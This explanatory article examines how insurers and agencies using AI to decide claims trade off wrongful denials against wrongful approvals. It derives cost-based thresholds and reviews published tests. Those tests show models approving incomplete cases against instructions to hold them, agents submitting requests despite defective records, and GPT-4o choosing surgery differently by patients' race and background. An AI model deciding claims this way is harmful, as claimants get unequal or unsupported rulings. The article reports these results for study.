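# Who sets the balance between wrongful denials and wrongful approvals when AI decides claims, benefits and appeals

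## What automated adjudication is and how it can be wrong

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide, or to help a person decide, whether someone qualifies for a service or a payment. Health insurers use it to approve or refuse treatment, and public agencies use it for unemployment pay, food aid and other benefits. The software ranges from a simple check of a date or billing code to an AI model that reads a case file and drafts a ruling. In a sixteen-state survey by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, 84 percent of health insurers said they used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business.

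Such a system can make two kinds of error. A false denial refuses a claim, benefit or appeal that meets the rules, and a false approval grants one that does not. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The deployer, meaning the insurer or agency that uses the system, therefore ends up with some balance between the two, whether or not anyone there chose it. The claimant is the person whose claim, benefit or appeal is being decided, including a patient whose doctor makes the request.

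Most of the evidence comes from a handful of US programmes. Medicare is federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and doctors directly, mostly after they have given the care. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, now covers more than half of beneficiaries. Its insurers receive a fixed payment per member and must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers. Medicaid, a joint federal and state programme, insures people on low incomes, often through private plans. Food aid (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program) helps low-income households buy groceries. The states decide who qualifies and spend mostly federal money.

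These programmes may be no worse run than private ones, but public funding brings reporting requirements and audits. Medicare Advantage insurers must tell the federal Medicare agency, CMS, how many requests for prior authorization (approval before care, as a condition of cover) they decided, how many they refused and how appeals ended. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, draws on those reports and puts the number of prior authorization decisions in traditional Medicare at just over 625,000. The insurers' reports do not break decisions down by type of service, though CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect that detail. In food aid, officials recheck a sample of cases every year, but the resulting payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments, not wrongful refusals.

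### One request, from hospital bed to appeal

Suppose an 80-year-old woman with Medicare Advantage has had surgery for a broken hip. Her doctor wants her to spend some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a common form of post-acute care (nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay). She will almost certainly need prior authorization, since 95 percent of Medicare Advantage members belong to plans that require it for such a stay, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

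Software may have played a part before anyone submits the request, because some insurers use it to decide which services need authorization. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reported that 26 of the 76 surveyed companies selling individual health plans were using, planning or exploring AI for that purpose. The survey covered commercial insurance, not Medicare Advantage, so it is only a rough guide to her case.

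The hospital then sends in the request. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) gives the fullest public account of what happens next. It is a majority staff report that drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. One company it describes, naviHealth, manages post-acute care for several insurers and belongs to UnitedHealthcare's parent company. Hospital staff could enter the patient's details in naviHealth's online portal or give them by phone. Phone coordinators asked a set list of questions and had instructions not to guide callers towards the answers. A reviewer may therefore never see a fact that the intake questions did not cover.

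The next step is to sort requests. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that divided requests into those it could approve automatically and those it would "force pend", meaning set aside for staff. The model factored in the existing denial rate for the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and the money the company could save on reviewers' time. If the woman's request goes to staff, a nurse or doctor opens the file, and a second tool can direct them to particular pages. In testing, UnitedHealthcare's version of this tool cut six to ten minutes from each review. According to the committee's minutes, the tool was never itself a valid reason to approve or deny a request.

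The federal regulation in FindLaw's *Organization determinations* requires a physician or other suitable health professional to review an expected denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. All three companies told the subcommittee that their software could only approve. In the state survey, 52 of the 76 companies reported an interest in AI for approvals, but only nine in AI for denials. Software that can only approve may still influence refusals. Reviewers at CVS could see what the company's tools had recommended, although CVS said it did not direct them to look.

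If a request is denied, the insurer sends a notice, which software can also draft. These notices often explain the denial poorly. KFF's *Prior Authorization Process Policies in Medicaid Managed Care* reports that federal reviewers found Medicaid notices can be long and full of jargon, and can omit the reason for the denial.

The patient can then appeal through as many as five levels, starting by asking the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds the denial or misses its deadline, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer hired by CMS. Further appeals go to the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, then the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal judge. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials likely to be appealed, so that staff could act on them earlier. The group said its aim was to make the correct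 decision early, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations inferred that the effort may have targeted cases likely to be appealed rather than wrongful denials in general.

### Fixed rules, predictive scores and language models

The software in these steps falls into three kinds, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

Fixed rules are instructions that people write in advance, such as to refuse payment if the provider is outside the network and has no authorization. They are easy to inspect and give the same answer every time, so an error in them can affect many claims. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, describes a $108 physical therapy claim that an insurer's payment system refused. The provider had several taxpayer numbers. The system should have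 sent the claim to a person to pick the right one, but a programming error made it choose a wrong one, so the provider appeared to be out of network. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general asked for the file, and it reported that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

A predictive score is a number that a statistical model estimates from past cases. A deployer that uses one to approve cases sets a threshold, the estimated probability of eligibility above which it approves a case, and the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. CVS built a model that estimated the probability of approval for inpatient requests, trained it on decisions from 2017 and most of 2018, and tested it on later requests at two thresholds, one meant to maximise savings and the other to maximise automatic approvals. It counted a "mistake" only when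 the model approved a request that the company's own staff would have refused, so the measure left out wrongful denials and assumed that the company's past judgment was correct. For Medicare Advantage members, the mistake rate was 1.5 percent at the first threshold and 2.1 percent at the second, a difference that CVS estimated would cost more than $8 million across nearly half a million requests. CVS began using the model in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only.

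Scores can also predict something other than eligibility. naviHealth's nH Predict uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how much post-acute care a patient will need. In one 2019 case, it projected 16.6 days in a nursing facility, and according to the patient's lawyer, further coverage was refused on day 17. UnitedHealthcare denies that the algorithm decided admissions. The timing suggests that the projection may have influenced the refusal, but a single case cannot show how often staff followed such projections.

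Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a case file and write the decision. Nevada's employment agency has worked with Google on one for appeals over unemployment pay. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the agency holds the hearing by video and transcribes it, the model compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and a referee (the official who hears the appeal) receives a recommended decision to verify. The agency, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reported in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75 percent. That figure deserves some caution because in March 2026 The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the tool was still weeks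 from use, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. In tests on old appeals, it had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and had not drawn on all the documents. The agency's director said that staff had fixed both problems.

Health insurers can buy similar tools. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models could check patient records against coverage rules and propose a determination for the insurer's review. It also offered Claude to doctors for writing appeals. One published version of Anthropic's *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, a sample set of instructions for insurers, uses a language model to extract the clinical facts and compare them with the coverage policy. Under fixed written rules, an invalid code or unmet criterion then leads to a recommended denial, while thin evidence leads to a request for more documents. An insurer can edit a few lines of text to make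 these rules stricter or more lenient, and so partly set the balance between false denials and false approvals.

### Counting the errors

Whatever the technology, every decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Claim meets the rules | Claim does not meet the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **System approves** | Correct approval | False approval |
| **System denies** | False denial | Correct denial |

The denial rate is the bottom row as a share of all claims. It is the easiest figure to obtain, but it shows little about error because it counts correct and false denials together. The false-denial rate is the number of false denials divided by the number of claims that meet the rules. It is easily confused with the share of denials that are wrong, which is the number of false denials divided by the total number of denials.

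The gap between these figures depends on the base rate, which here means the share of incoming claims that meet the rules. The table shows how a hypothetical system would handle two batches of 100 claims if it wrongly refused one in ten eligible claims and correctly refused eight in ten ineligible ones.

| | 90 of 100 eligible | 50 of 100 eligible |
|---|---|---|
| False denials | 9 | 5 |
| Correct denials | 8 | 40 |
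| False approvals | 2 | 10 |
| Denial rate | 17% | 45% |
| False-denial rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 53% | 11% |

The system is the same in both columns. In the first batch it refuses far fewer people, but more than half of its refusals are mistakes because so few of the claims are ineligible. Requests for care that a doctor has already ordered are probably more like the first batch than the second.

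Real data rarely cover all four outcomes (correct approvals, wrongful approvals, correct denials and wrongful denials). Medicare Advantage insurers denied 5 percent of prior authorization requests in 2018. For its 2022 report, HHS OIG had coding experts and physicians review a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019, and estimated that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Together, these figures imply six or seven false denials in every 1,000 requests. They can't be used to calculate the false-denial rate, which is the share of eligible requests that were denied, because the study sampled only denials and the total number of eligible requests is unknown.

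Whether a denial is wrong depends on the rules used to judge it, and the study also found disagreement over what those rules were. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, but CMS officials told the inspector general that insurers could add their own clinical criteria if these did not contradict Medicare's. Since 2024, insurers have been allowed to use internal criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established.

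A change in the denial rate is just as hard to interpret. When UnitedHealthcare tested its sorting model, denials rose, and the company said this was because staff were now finding evidence against approval that the original review had missed. If so, the model had reduced false approvals. But denials would also have risen if the model had increased false denials, and the minutes that the Senate staff obtained do not show which happened. Overall accuracy does not help much either. Nevada's contract with Google requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times in ten, and a system could meet that standard even if all its errors were false denials.

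### Who bears each error, and who chose the system

A false denial leaves the woman with the broken hip to pay for the nursing facility herself, go without, or wait in hospital while she appeals. The average nursing facility stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023. KFF puts the average delay after an initial refusal of post-acute care at five to six days, during which many Medicare Advantage members owe a daily charge for the hospital bed. An unemployed worker who is falsely denied benefits loses that income while earning no wage.

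A false approval costs the payer, which in traditional Medicare and state benefits is ultimately the taxpayer. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives the same payment for a member whether or not she goes to a nursing facility, so it pays for the stay out of its own funds. The sums involved give insurers a strong reason to avoid false approvals. In 2022 CVS estimated that automating as many as 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, while 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. That is about $76 per automated approval and $11,000 per denial.

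Either kind of error can hurt either the claimant or the payer. Agencies sometimes reclaim money they paid by mistake, which shifts the cost of a false approval to the claimant. False denials can also hurt an insurer, because appeals take staff time and losing one before the independent reviewer lowers the plan's public quality rating. But insurers face these consequences only when someone appeals, and few patients do.

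Claimants have little say in any of this. A retiree can choose among Medicare Advantage plans, but she cannot look up how often each one refuses nursing care, because insurers do not have to report it. She is even less likely to choose the contractor that processes her request. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that in June 2024 the contractor naviHealth processed half of all nursing facility requests to the 19 insurers under review. Her premiums and taxes help fund the system, but the insurer is the customer of the vendor, the company that builds or runs it.

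Unemployment insurance claimants cannot even choose a plan. Nevada pays a total of $2.6 million for its tool, and the agency can put an appeal through it without the claimant's consent. Speaking to The Nevada Independent about the contract with Google, Dina Neal, a state senator who has sponsored a bill on AI oversight, asked, "where does the Nevada citizen fit inside of that relationship?"

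## Turning the costs of error into a decision rule

A deployer with a good estimate of how likely each claimant is to qualify still has to decide how high that likelihood must be for approval. Decision theory has a standard method for setting this threshold, which starts from the cost of each kind of error.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the estimated probability that a claimant qualifies, C_FA the cost of a false approval and C_FD the cost of a false denial. Approving is a mistake only if the claimant does not qualify, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of approving is (1 − p) × C_FA. Denying is a mistake only if the claimant does qualify, so its expected cost is p × C_FD. Approval costs no more than denial when

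(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_FD

and solving for p gives

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FD).

The right-hand side is the threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a false denial is nine times as bad as a false approval, the threshold falls to 0.1.

The formula also works in reverse, so anyone who learns a deployer's approval threshold can work out the cost ratio it implies, even if the deployer never wrote that ratio down. A deployer that approves only above some threshold t is acting as if a false denial cost (1 − t)/t times as much as a false approval. At a threshold of 0.95, that is one nineteenth as much.

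In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the computer scientist Charles Elkan (2001) gave the general form of this result for software that learns from past cases. He pointed out that the best decision can go against the more probable answer. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost it much more than refusing a legitimate one. Elkan also noted that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. A deployer that asks only for the most accurate system has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to.

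### A worked example

Suppose an insurer loses $10,000 on each false approval. If it counts only its own expense from a false denial, say $1,000 for handling complaints and appeals, the threshold is 10,000/11,000, or about 0.91. If it also counts the harm to the patient and puts the total cost of a false denial at $40,000, the threshold is 10,000/50,000, or 0.20.

Now suppose that 1,000 requests arrive in five equal bands and that the probabilities are accurate.

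| Probability of eligibility | Eligible | Ineligible | Decision at 0.91 | Decision at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 180 | Deny | Deny |
| 0.30 | 60 | 140 | Deny | Approve |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | Deny | Approve |
| 0.70 | 140 | 60 | Deny | Approve |
| 0.95 | 190 | 10 | Approve | Approve |

The next table adds up the errors and prices them both ways.

| | Threshold 0.91 | Threshold 0.20 |
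|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 10 | 310 |
| False denials | 320 | 20 |
| Total cost if a false denial costs $1,000 | $420,000 | $3,120,000 |
| Total cost if a false denial costs $40,000 | $12,900,000 | $3,900,000 |

Each threshold is much cheaper than the other under the costs used to set it. If the insurer moves from the first to the second, it wrongly denies 300 fewer eligible people but pays 300 more claims that do not meet the rules. The lenient threshold is better whenever a false denial costs more than $10,000, so the insurer can choose between them without an exact figure for the patient's harm.

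Both thresholds produce 330 errors, so the system is 67 percent accurate with either. Accuracy alone would not show that one threshold refuses 63 percent of eligible people and the other 4 percent. A threshold of 0.5 would be more accurate, with 250 errors, but it would cost $1.78 million under the first set of costs and $4.9 million under the second, so it is not the best choice under either.

### Which costs to count

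An insurer spends the same $10,000 whether the claim it pays is valid or invalid. Elkan's method assumes that a wrong decision costs more than the right decision would have cost in the same case. If only the insurer's cash is counted, that assumption fails for eligible claimants, because approving one costs $10,000 and refusing one costs $1,000. Elkan showed that the cheapest policy is then to give every case the same answer, which here means denying everyone. The worked example avoids this result only because it does not count money the insurer owes as a loss.

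Organizations do not always separate wrongful denials from correct ones when they count savings. CVS's estimate of the medical costs it had saved, for example, appears to include every denial. A vendor paid a share of the savings has reason to count the same way.

An analyst might also count the same money twice, by recording a $10,000 loss whenever staff approve an ineligible claim and a $10,000 saving whenever they refuse one. Adding the two entries together doubles C_FA and raises the insurer's threshold from 0.91 to 0.95. Elkan advised measuring every outcome from one fixed baseline, the position just before the decision.

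The costs also have to be comparable, but they rarely come in the same unit. Elkan noted that a cost could be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. The formula still has to convert between an insurer's dollars and a patient's lost recovery. No market sets that rate, and the $40,000 in the example is an assumption. A deployer that finds such a figure distasteful can instead ask how many false approvals it would accept to prevent one false denial. At a threshold of 0.20 it would accept four, because one of every five claims right at the threshold is eligible and the other four are not. At 0.91 it would refuse ten eligible people to avoid paying one ineligible claim.

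A single threshold for all claims is hard to defend because costs vary from case to case. In a short note, *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan described work with Bianca Zadrozny on estimating each case's costs as well as its probability. If a false denial cost $1,000 for both the $112 walker and the average $16,000 nursing facility stay mentioned earlier, the threshold would be 0.10 for the walker and 0.94 for the stay. A false denial of nursing care probably does far more harm than that, which would lower the threshold for the stay.

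### Where the probabilities come from

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the claims scored 0.7 qualify. Many models rank cases roughly correctly but estimate their probabilities poorly. Elkan noted that naive Bayes classifiers, a common type, tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1. His remedy was to find by experiment which score corresponds to the intended threshold.

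Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a machine learning group at the University of Munich, describe a similar method. The analyst tries many thresholds on past cases that the model did not learn from and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. In the slides' example of German loan applications, the formula gave a threshold of 0.75, but the lowest-cost threshold for one popular type of model was substantially different.

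Probabilities also become inaccurate when the mix of claims changes. Elkan derived a correction that assumes only the proportions of eligible and ineligible claims have changed, not what each kind looks like. If 90 percent of claims in a population qualify, a claim that scores 0.9 is as likely to qualify as the average claim. In a population where half of claims qualify, the same claim should score 0.5. An insurer that moved its model from the first population to the second without correcting it would approve some claims that had only a 50 percent chance of qualifying.

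Language models can give a probability if asked, but a deployer should not assume that it is calibrated. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a complication of bleeding in the brain, and found that the model's confidence score was not a reliable indicator of its accuracy. Because the study tested medical forecasts rather than coverage decisions, it is only a reason to test such scores before using them.

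Checking calibration requires a record of who truly qualified, and few deployers have one. CVS relied on its own past decisions. Outside rulings are a partial alternative. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) builds a prediction task from independent appeals in New York and California. Given a short description of the denied care, a model predicts whether the reviewer will overturn or uphold the denial, or labels the description insufficient. Appeal records cover only the denials that someone appealed, and they contain no false approvals because nobody appeals those.

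For some benefits, even experts with the same file disagree about who qualifies. Polish disability boards must decide whether a person needs constant or long-term help because of a limited capacity for independent living, which the regulations define by "basic life needs". *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models judged fictional cases of conditions such as autism and ADHD. Each person judged ten cases. On average, the psychologists found that 5.35 of the ten met the test and the physicians 3.67, although the two groups rated the patients' functioning similarly.

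Interviews suggested that the two groups disagreed because most physicians took basic life needs to mean tasks such as eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists also included communication and relationships. The language models mostly applied the physicians' reading and granted support about as often as the physicians did. The samples were small, but the problem for calibration is clear enough. A model that matched the physicians perfectly would look far too strict to the psychologists, and more data would not settle which group was right, because someone first has to decide what the rule means.

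### Delay, and the option of asking for more

Besides approving or denying a case, the deployer can ask for more documents or send the case to a person, both of which take time. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) describes prior authorization as a policy instrument that determines how quickly patients can get covered care. Delay is therefore a separate cost, and it affects people who eventually win approval as well as those who do not.

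Let R be the cost of referring a case, including staff time and the claimant's wait. For simplicity, this rule assumes that the extra review always reaches the right answer, although real reviewers make mistakes. Referral then has the lowest expected cost when R is lower than the expected cost of approving and the expected cost of denying, which happens when p lies between R/C_FD and 1 − R/C_FA. The deployer now has two thresholds, and it denies claims below the lower one, approves claims above the upper one and refers the rest.

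Suppose a referral in the worked example takes $200 of staff time and costs the patient $1,800 in delay.

| | Payer's costs only | Patient's costs included |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false denial | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of a referral | $200 | $2,000 |
| Deny at once | Below 0.20 | Below 0.05 |
| Refer | 0.20 to 0.98 | 0.05 to 0.80 |
| Approve at once | Above 0.98 | Above 0.80 |

The payer that ignores delay sends even the 0.95 band for further review, although 190 of those 200 patients qualify. It saves more by catching the ten ineligible claims than it spends on staff, and it doesn't bear the cost of the patients' wait. When the calculation includes patients' costs, the payer approves that band immediately. It also sends the 0.10 band, which it would otherwise have refused outright, to a reviewer who can find the 20 eligible patients. These changes lower the total cost, including patients'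 costs, from $3.9 million to $1.7 million.

The gain depends on the review happening. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of food-aid call centres, describes a case in which applicants had to complete a telephone interview through an automated system that many could not get past. The judge held that denying applicants for not completing the interview was wrongful, because the outcome depended on whether they could get through on the phone. The interview nominally gave the agency more evidence before it decided, but for applicants who could not reach anyone, the requirement amounted to a denial unrelated to the probability that they qualified.

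### Thresholds that the law sets

Legislatures and courts have long made this choice, mostly without numbers. In an ordinary US civil case, the person bringing the claim must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not. This corresponds to a threshold just above 0.5, which treats the two errors as about equally harmful. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court gave much the same reason for the standard, saying that the two sides share the risk of error about equally. The court required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, to commit a mentally ill person involuntarily, because a wrongful commitment does more harm than a wrongful release.

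By contrast, section 5107 of title 38 of the US Code requires the Department of Veterans Affairs to give claimants the benefit of the doubt when there is "an approximate balance of positive and negative evidence" on an issue that matters to the claim. Under the ordinary standard, whoever has to prove the case would lose such a tie. In *Lynch v. McDonough* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the benefit-of-the-doubt rule does not apply once the evidence persuasively favours one side.

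The difference can affect many people if many cases are close. In the worked example, the ordinary standard would deny the 200 requests in the 0.50 band, and the veterans' rule would approve them. By choosing the veterans' rule, Congress would in effect replace 100 false denials with 100 false approvals, leaving the total number of errors at 250.

Legal standards and cost-based thresholds can easily conflict. An insurer that used 0.91 would refuse all 200 requests in the 0.70 band, though each of those patients is more likely than not to qualify. If they appealed to a judge who applied the ordinary standard to the same evidence, all of them should win. Most will not appeal, so the insurer's threshold will determine their outcomes.

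Courts also tend to apply the standard to each disputed fact rather than to the claim as a whole. If a benefit depends on two independent facts and each has a probability of 0.7, a claimant has proved both on the ordinary standard. But the probability that both are true is only 0.49, so a system that scored the whole claim against a threshold of 0.5 would deny it. With eleven independent conditions at 0.95 each, the overall probability is 0.57. A deployer that wants its software to follow the legal standard needs to know whether that standard applies to each fact or to the whole claim.

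### Where the threshold sits in each kind of system

Fixed rules usually contain no probabilities, so their strictness depends on how many conditions they set and how they combine them. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, turned the federal eligibility rules for food aid, public housing and student aid into software and ran every possible combination of the facts through it. In all three programmes, a single disqualifying condition is enough for a denial. The food-aid rules, simplified to a one-person household, denied 3,108 of 3,456 combinations, and 2,176 of those denials had at least two independent reasons. These are counts of possible combinations and do not show how many real applicants are denied. Adding another disqualifying condition to such rules can never turn a denial into an approval, so each addition leaves the system as strict as before or stricter.

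A rule's strictness also depends on how much proof it requires for each condition. If it treats an empty field as a failed condition, it will deny people who qualify but left something out, whereas treating the field as satisfied will approve people who do not qualify.

With a predictive score, the threshold is usually a visible number, like the two that CVS tested. But a deployer can also change the balance by reweighting the training data. Elkan worked out the exact adjustment for a method that always uses a threshold of 0.5. Giving each ineligible example ten times its normal weight makes the method behave as if the threshold were 0.91, while a quarter of the normal weight has the effect of a 0.20 threshold. Someone who inspected the finished software would find a threshold of 0.5 in both cases. Elkan recommended against reweighting, partly because it has little effect on some common methods,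 and advised deployers to train on the data as they are and apply the threshold openly afterwards.

A language model may not have a single number as its threshold for approval, but the wording of its instructions can set one. One instruction might tell it to approve a claim unless the file contradicts a criterion, and another to approve only if the file documents every criterion. Both give the same answer on a complete file, but when a document is missing, the first leads to approval and the second to denial. Leaving aside whether a model should follow an instruction as harsh as the second, whoever writes the instruction sets a threshold for every incomplete file, and may not realise it. An instruction that allows a third answer, such as a request for the missing document, creates the middle zone described above.

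### Tests of language models as adjudicators

Few published tests of how language models handle these choices separate the two kinds of error. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) do so in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, where they tested six models on the South Korean national insurer's rules for gynaecological cancer drugs. They wrote three invented cases for each of 74 treatments: one in which the patient met every condition, one in which at least one condition clearly failed, and one in which a necessary fact was missing. Each model received the official guideline and could answer eligible, ineligible or undeterminable. Three cancer specialists and an insurance review nurse checked the reference answers.

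The models did well on complete files, failing to approve 1.4 to 6.8 percent of eligible cases and failing to reject 2.7 to 13.5 percent of ineligible ones. These figures are upper limits on the false-denial and false-approval rates, because some of the failures were answers of "undeterminable". The models did much worse on the third group.

| Model | Missing fact: approved | Missing fact: denied | Missing fact: held as undeterminable |
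|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 1% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 1% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 42% | 3% | 55% |

When the models guessed on incomplete cases, they nearly always guessed in the patient's favour, although the instructions had told them to hold those cases. A revised prompt that made them check each condition in turn did not significantly improve the results. The models did worst on uterine cancer, where a single treatment could have up to eleven conditions, and correctly held only 17 percent of its incomplete cases.

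The cost formula may favour approving an incomplete file if most patients with a missing treatment history turn out to qualify and a false denial is very harmful. Seo and colleagues instead applied a strict administrative rule, under which any missing fact prevents a decision. The cost of a wrong guess also depends on the payment system. Korea's insurer reviews claims after the patient has had the drug, so a hospital that relied on a false approval could lose the drug's full price, typically about $2,200 to $4,400 per treatment cycle.

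A missing fact can also let irrelevant details influence the decision. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* (Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in the role of an insurer's medical reviewer with limited resources. The model had to choose between a complex tissue transplant from the forearm and a cheaper skin graft to rebuild a patient's tongue after cancer surgery. Across 19,900 simulations, the cancer stayed the same and the patient's background changed. The model chose the transplant for 73 percent of 30-year-old Asian men, 30 percent of 30-year-old Black men and 16 percent of 55-year-old heavy drinkers.

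The researchers deliberately left details of the tumour out of the prompt, so neither option was wrong and the study cannot give error rates. The transplant rate also did not always rise with wealth. The model chose the transplant 64 percent of the time for one poor district of Los Angeles, against 36 percent for wealthy Danville. When the researchers added the size and position of the expected wound, the model chose the transplant at least 98 percent of the time for nearly every combination of age, race, sex and income. But they also told the model that the transplant would give better function, which came close to supplying the answer. Even then, the rate was only 77 percent for drinkers and 60 percent for people who used illegal drugs.

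An AI system may recognise that a file is incomplete and still go ahead with it. *Hard to Halt* (Nie, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that filled in an insurer's web form on the doctor's side of prior authorization, requesting genetic sequencing. Some of the 836 invented patient records had defects that should have led the agent to hold the request, but the two larger models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, almost never did so. Yet when the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the records outside the browser, it identified 91 percent of the problems. An insurer that tests a model's judgment on its own may therefore not learn what the complete system will do with a deficient file.

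*InsClaimBench* (2026), the largest test of claim decisions, reports accuracy without separating wrongful denials from wrongful approvals, so its accuracy figures would not help an insurer choose a threshold. The test, from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, contains 3,780 synthetic claims for car, property and health insurance. Six models correctly decided whether to pay in 74 to 80 percent of all cases and 65 to 74 percent of medical expense claims. Four claims experts averaged 97 percent on a sample of about a tenth of the case families.

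*InsClaimBench* tested whether models changed their conclusions when selected facts in a claim were changed. When models had correctly answered a main question, such as whether the policy covered the event, and the new facts should have reversed that answer, they got the new answer wrong 29 to 40 percent of the time. Asking a claimant for a missing document does little good if the system then reaches the same answer as before.

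Finally, a system may fail to reach any decision. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole cases in simulated health care software, with a handbook of 1,290 documents. On the insurer's side, the best agent completed 41 percent of tasks. This measure is stricter than decision accuracy, because an agent had to get every required step and document right as well as the ruling. When one agent requested care and another reviewed the request, none of the 23 cases passed, and in 18 of them the medical director's decision was never finished. A count of false denials and false approvals would leave out those 18 cases, even though the patients would still be waiting for a decision.

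The amount of guidance in the handbook affected how sure the agents needed to be before acting, although nobody had set out to adjust a threshold. Without the chapters on insurance procedure, one agent's success rate on the insurer's tasks fell from 32 to 17 percent. On the doctor's side, the same agent did slightly better when both those chapters and the medical policies were missing than when only one of them was. When it had only part of the handbook, it checked exhaustively and declined to submit requests when it was uncertain.

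All these tests used invented cases. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and current systems may well be more accurate. A deployer would still need to run a test on its own files, with its own instructions, and count the two kinds of error separately. The test should include a realistic share of incomplete files, because the models' answers varied most on those.

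## Deciding who has authority to set the balance

In the worked example, the threshold fell from 0.91 to 0.20 once the insurer counted the patient's harm as well as its own expenses. The right threshold depends on how much a programme should spend on ineligible claims to spare one eligible person a refusal, which more data about the claims would not settle. The deployer, the legislature (or a regulator acting for it), the vendor and the claimants can each make a serious case that they should set that amount.

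### The deployer and the legislature

A deployer knows its own costs best. It holds the claims records, knows how many reviewers it has, and can move a threshold within days when the mix of claims changes. It is also responsible for its budget. A Medicare Advantage insurer that approves too freely pays for the extra claims out of a fixed income, and a state agency that overspends has to explain itself to the legislature. An outside body that set the threshold without paying any claims would have little reason to control spending.

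The deployer does not bear most of the harm from a false denial. An economist might leave the deployer in charge but make it pay more for false denials. If a regulator fined the insurer in the worked example $39,000 for each false denial, the insurer's cost for each one would rise from $1,000 to $40,000, and it would choose the 0.20 threshold out of financial self-interest. But a regulator can fine only the false denials it finds. If it found one in ten, the fine would have to be $390,000 to have the same effect, which would be hard to defend for a single refused claim.

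The argument for letting the legislature set the balance is that it is a question of public values. Neither actuaries nor engineers have special authority over how many eligible people a programme may turn away to save money. Voters can remove legislators who get it wrong, and a statute applies the same standard to everyone. Congress explicitly told the Department of Veterans Affairs to resolve evenly balanced cases in the claimant's favour, but it is rarely so clear. The Medicare statute limits cover to care that is "reasonable and necessary" without specifying how sure a reviewer must be that a treatment qualifies. Legislatures can also choose badly, as with the federal penalties for food-aid payment errors, which do not take wrongful refusals into account.

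Regulators can be more specific. US federal agencies usually make rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which they publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron (2008) argued that automation lets agencies make policy without this step. Programmers have to turn a statute into exact instructions, and where the statute is vague they decide the details themselves. The code then binds claimants as a rule would, although nobody proposed it in public and a court may have no record to review. In Colorado's benefits system, one of Citron's examples, programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were in neither state nor federal law.

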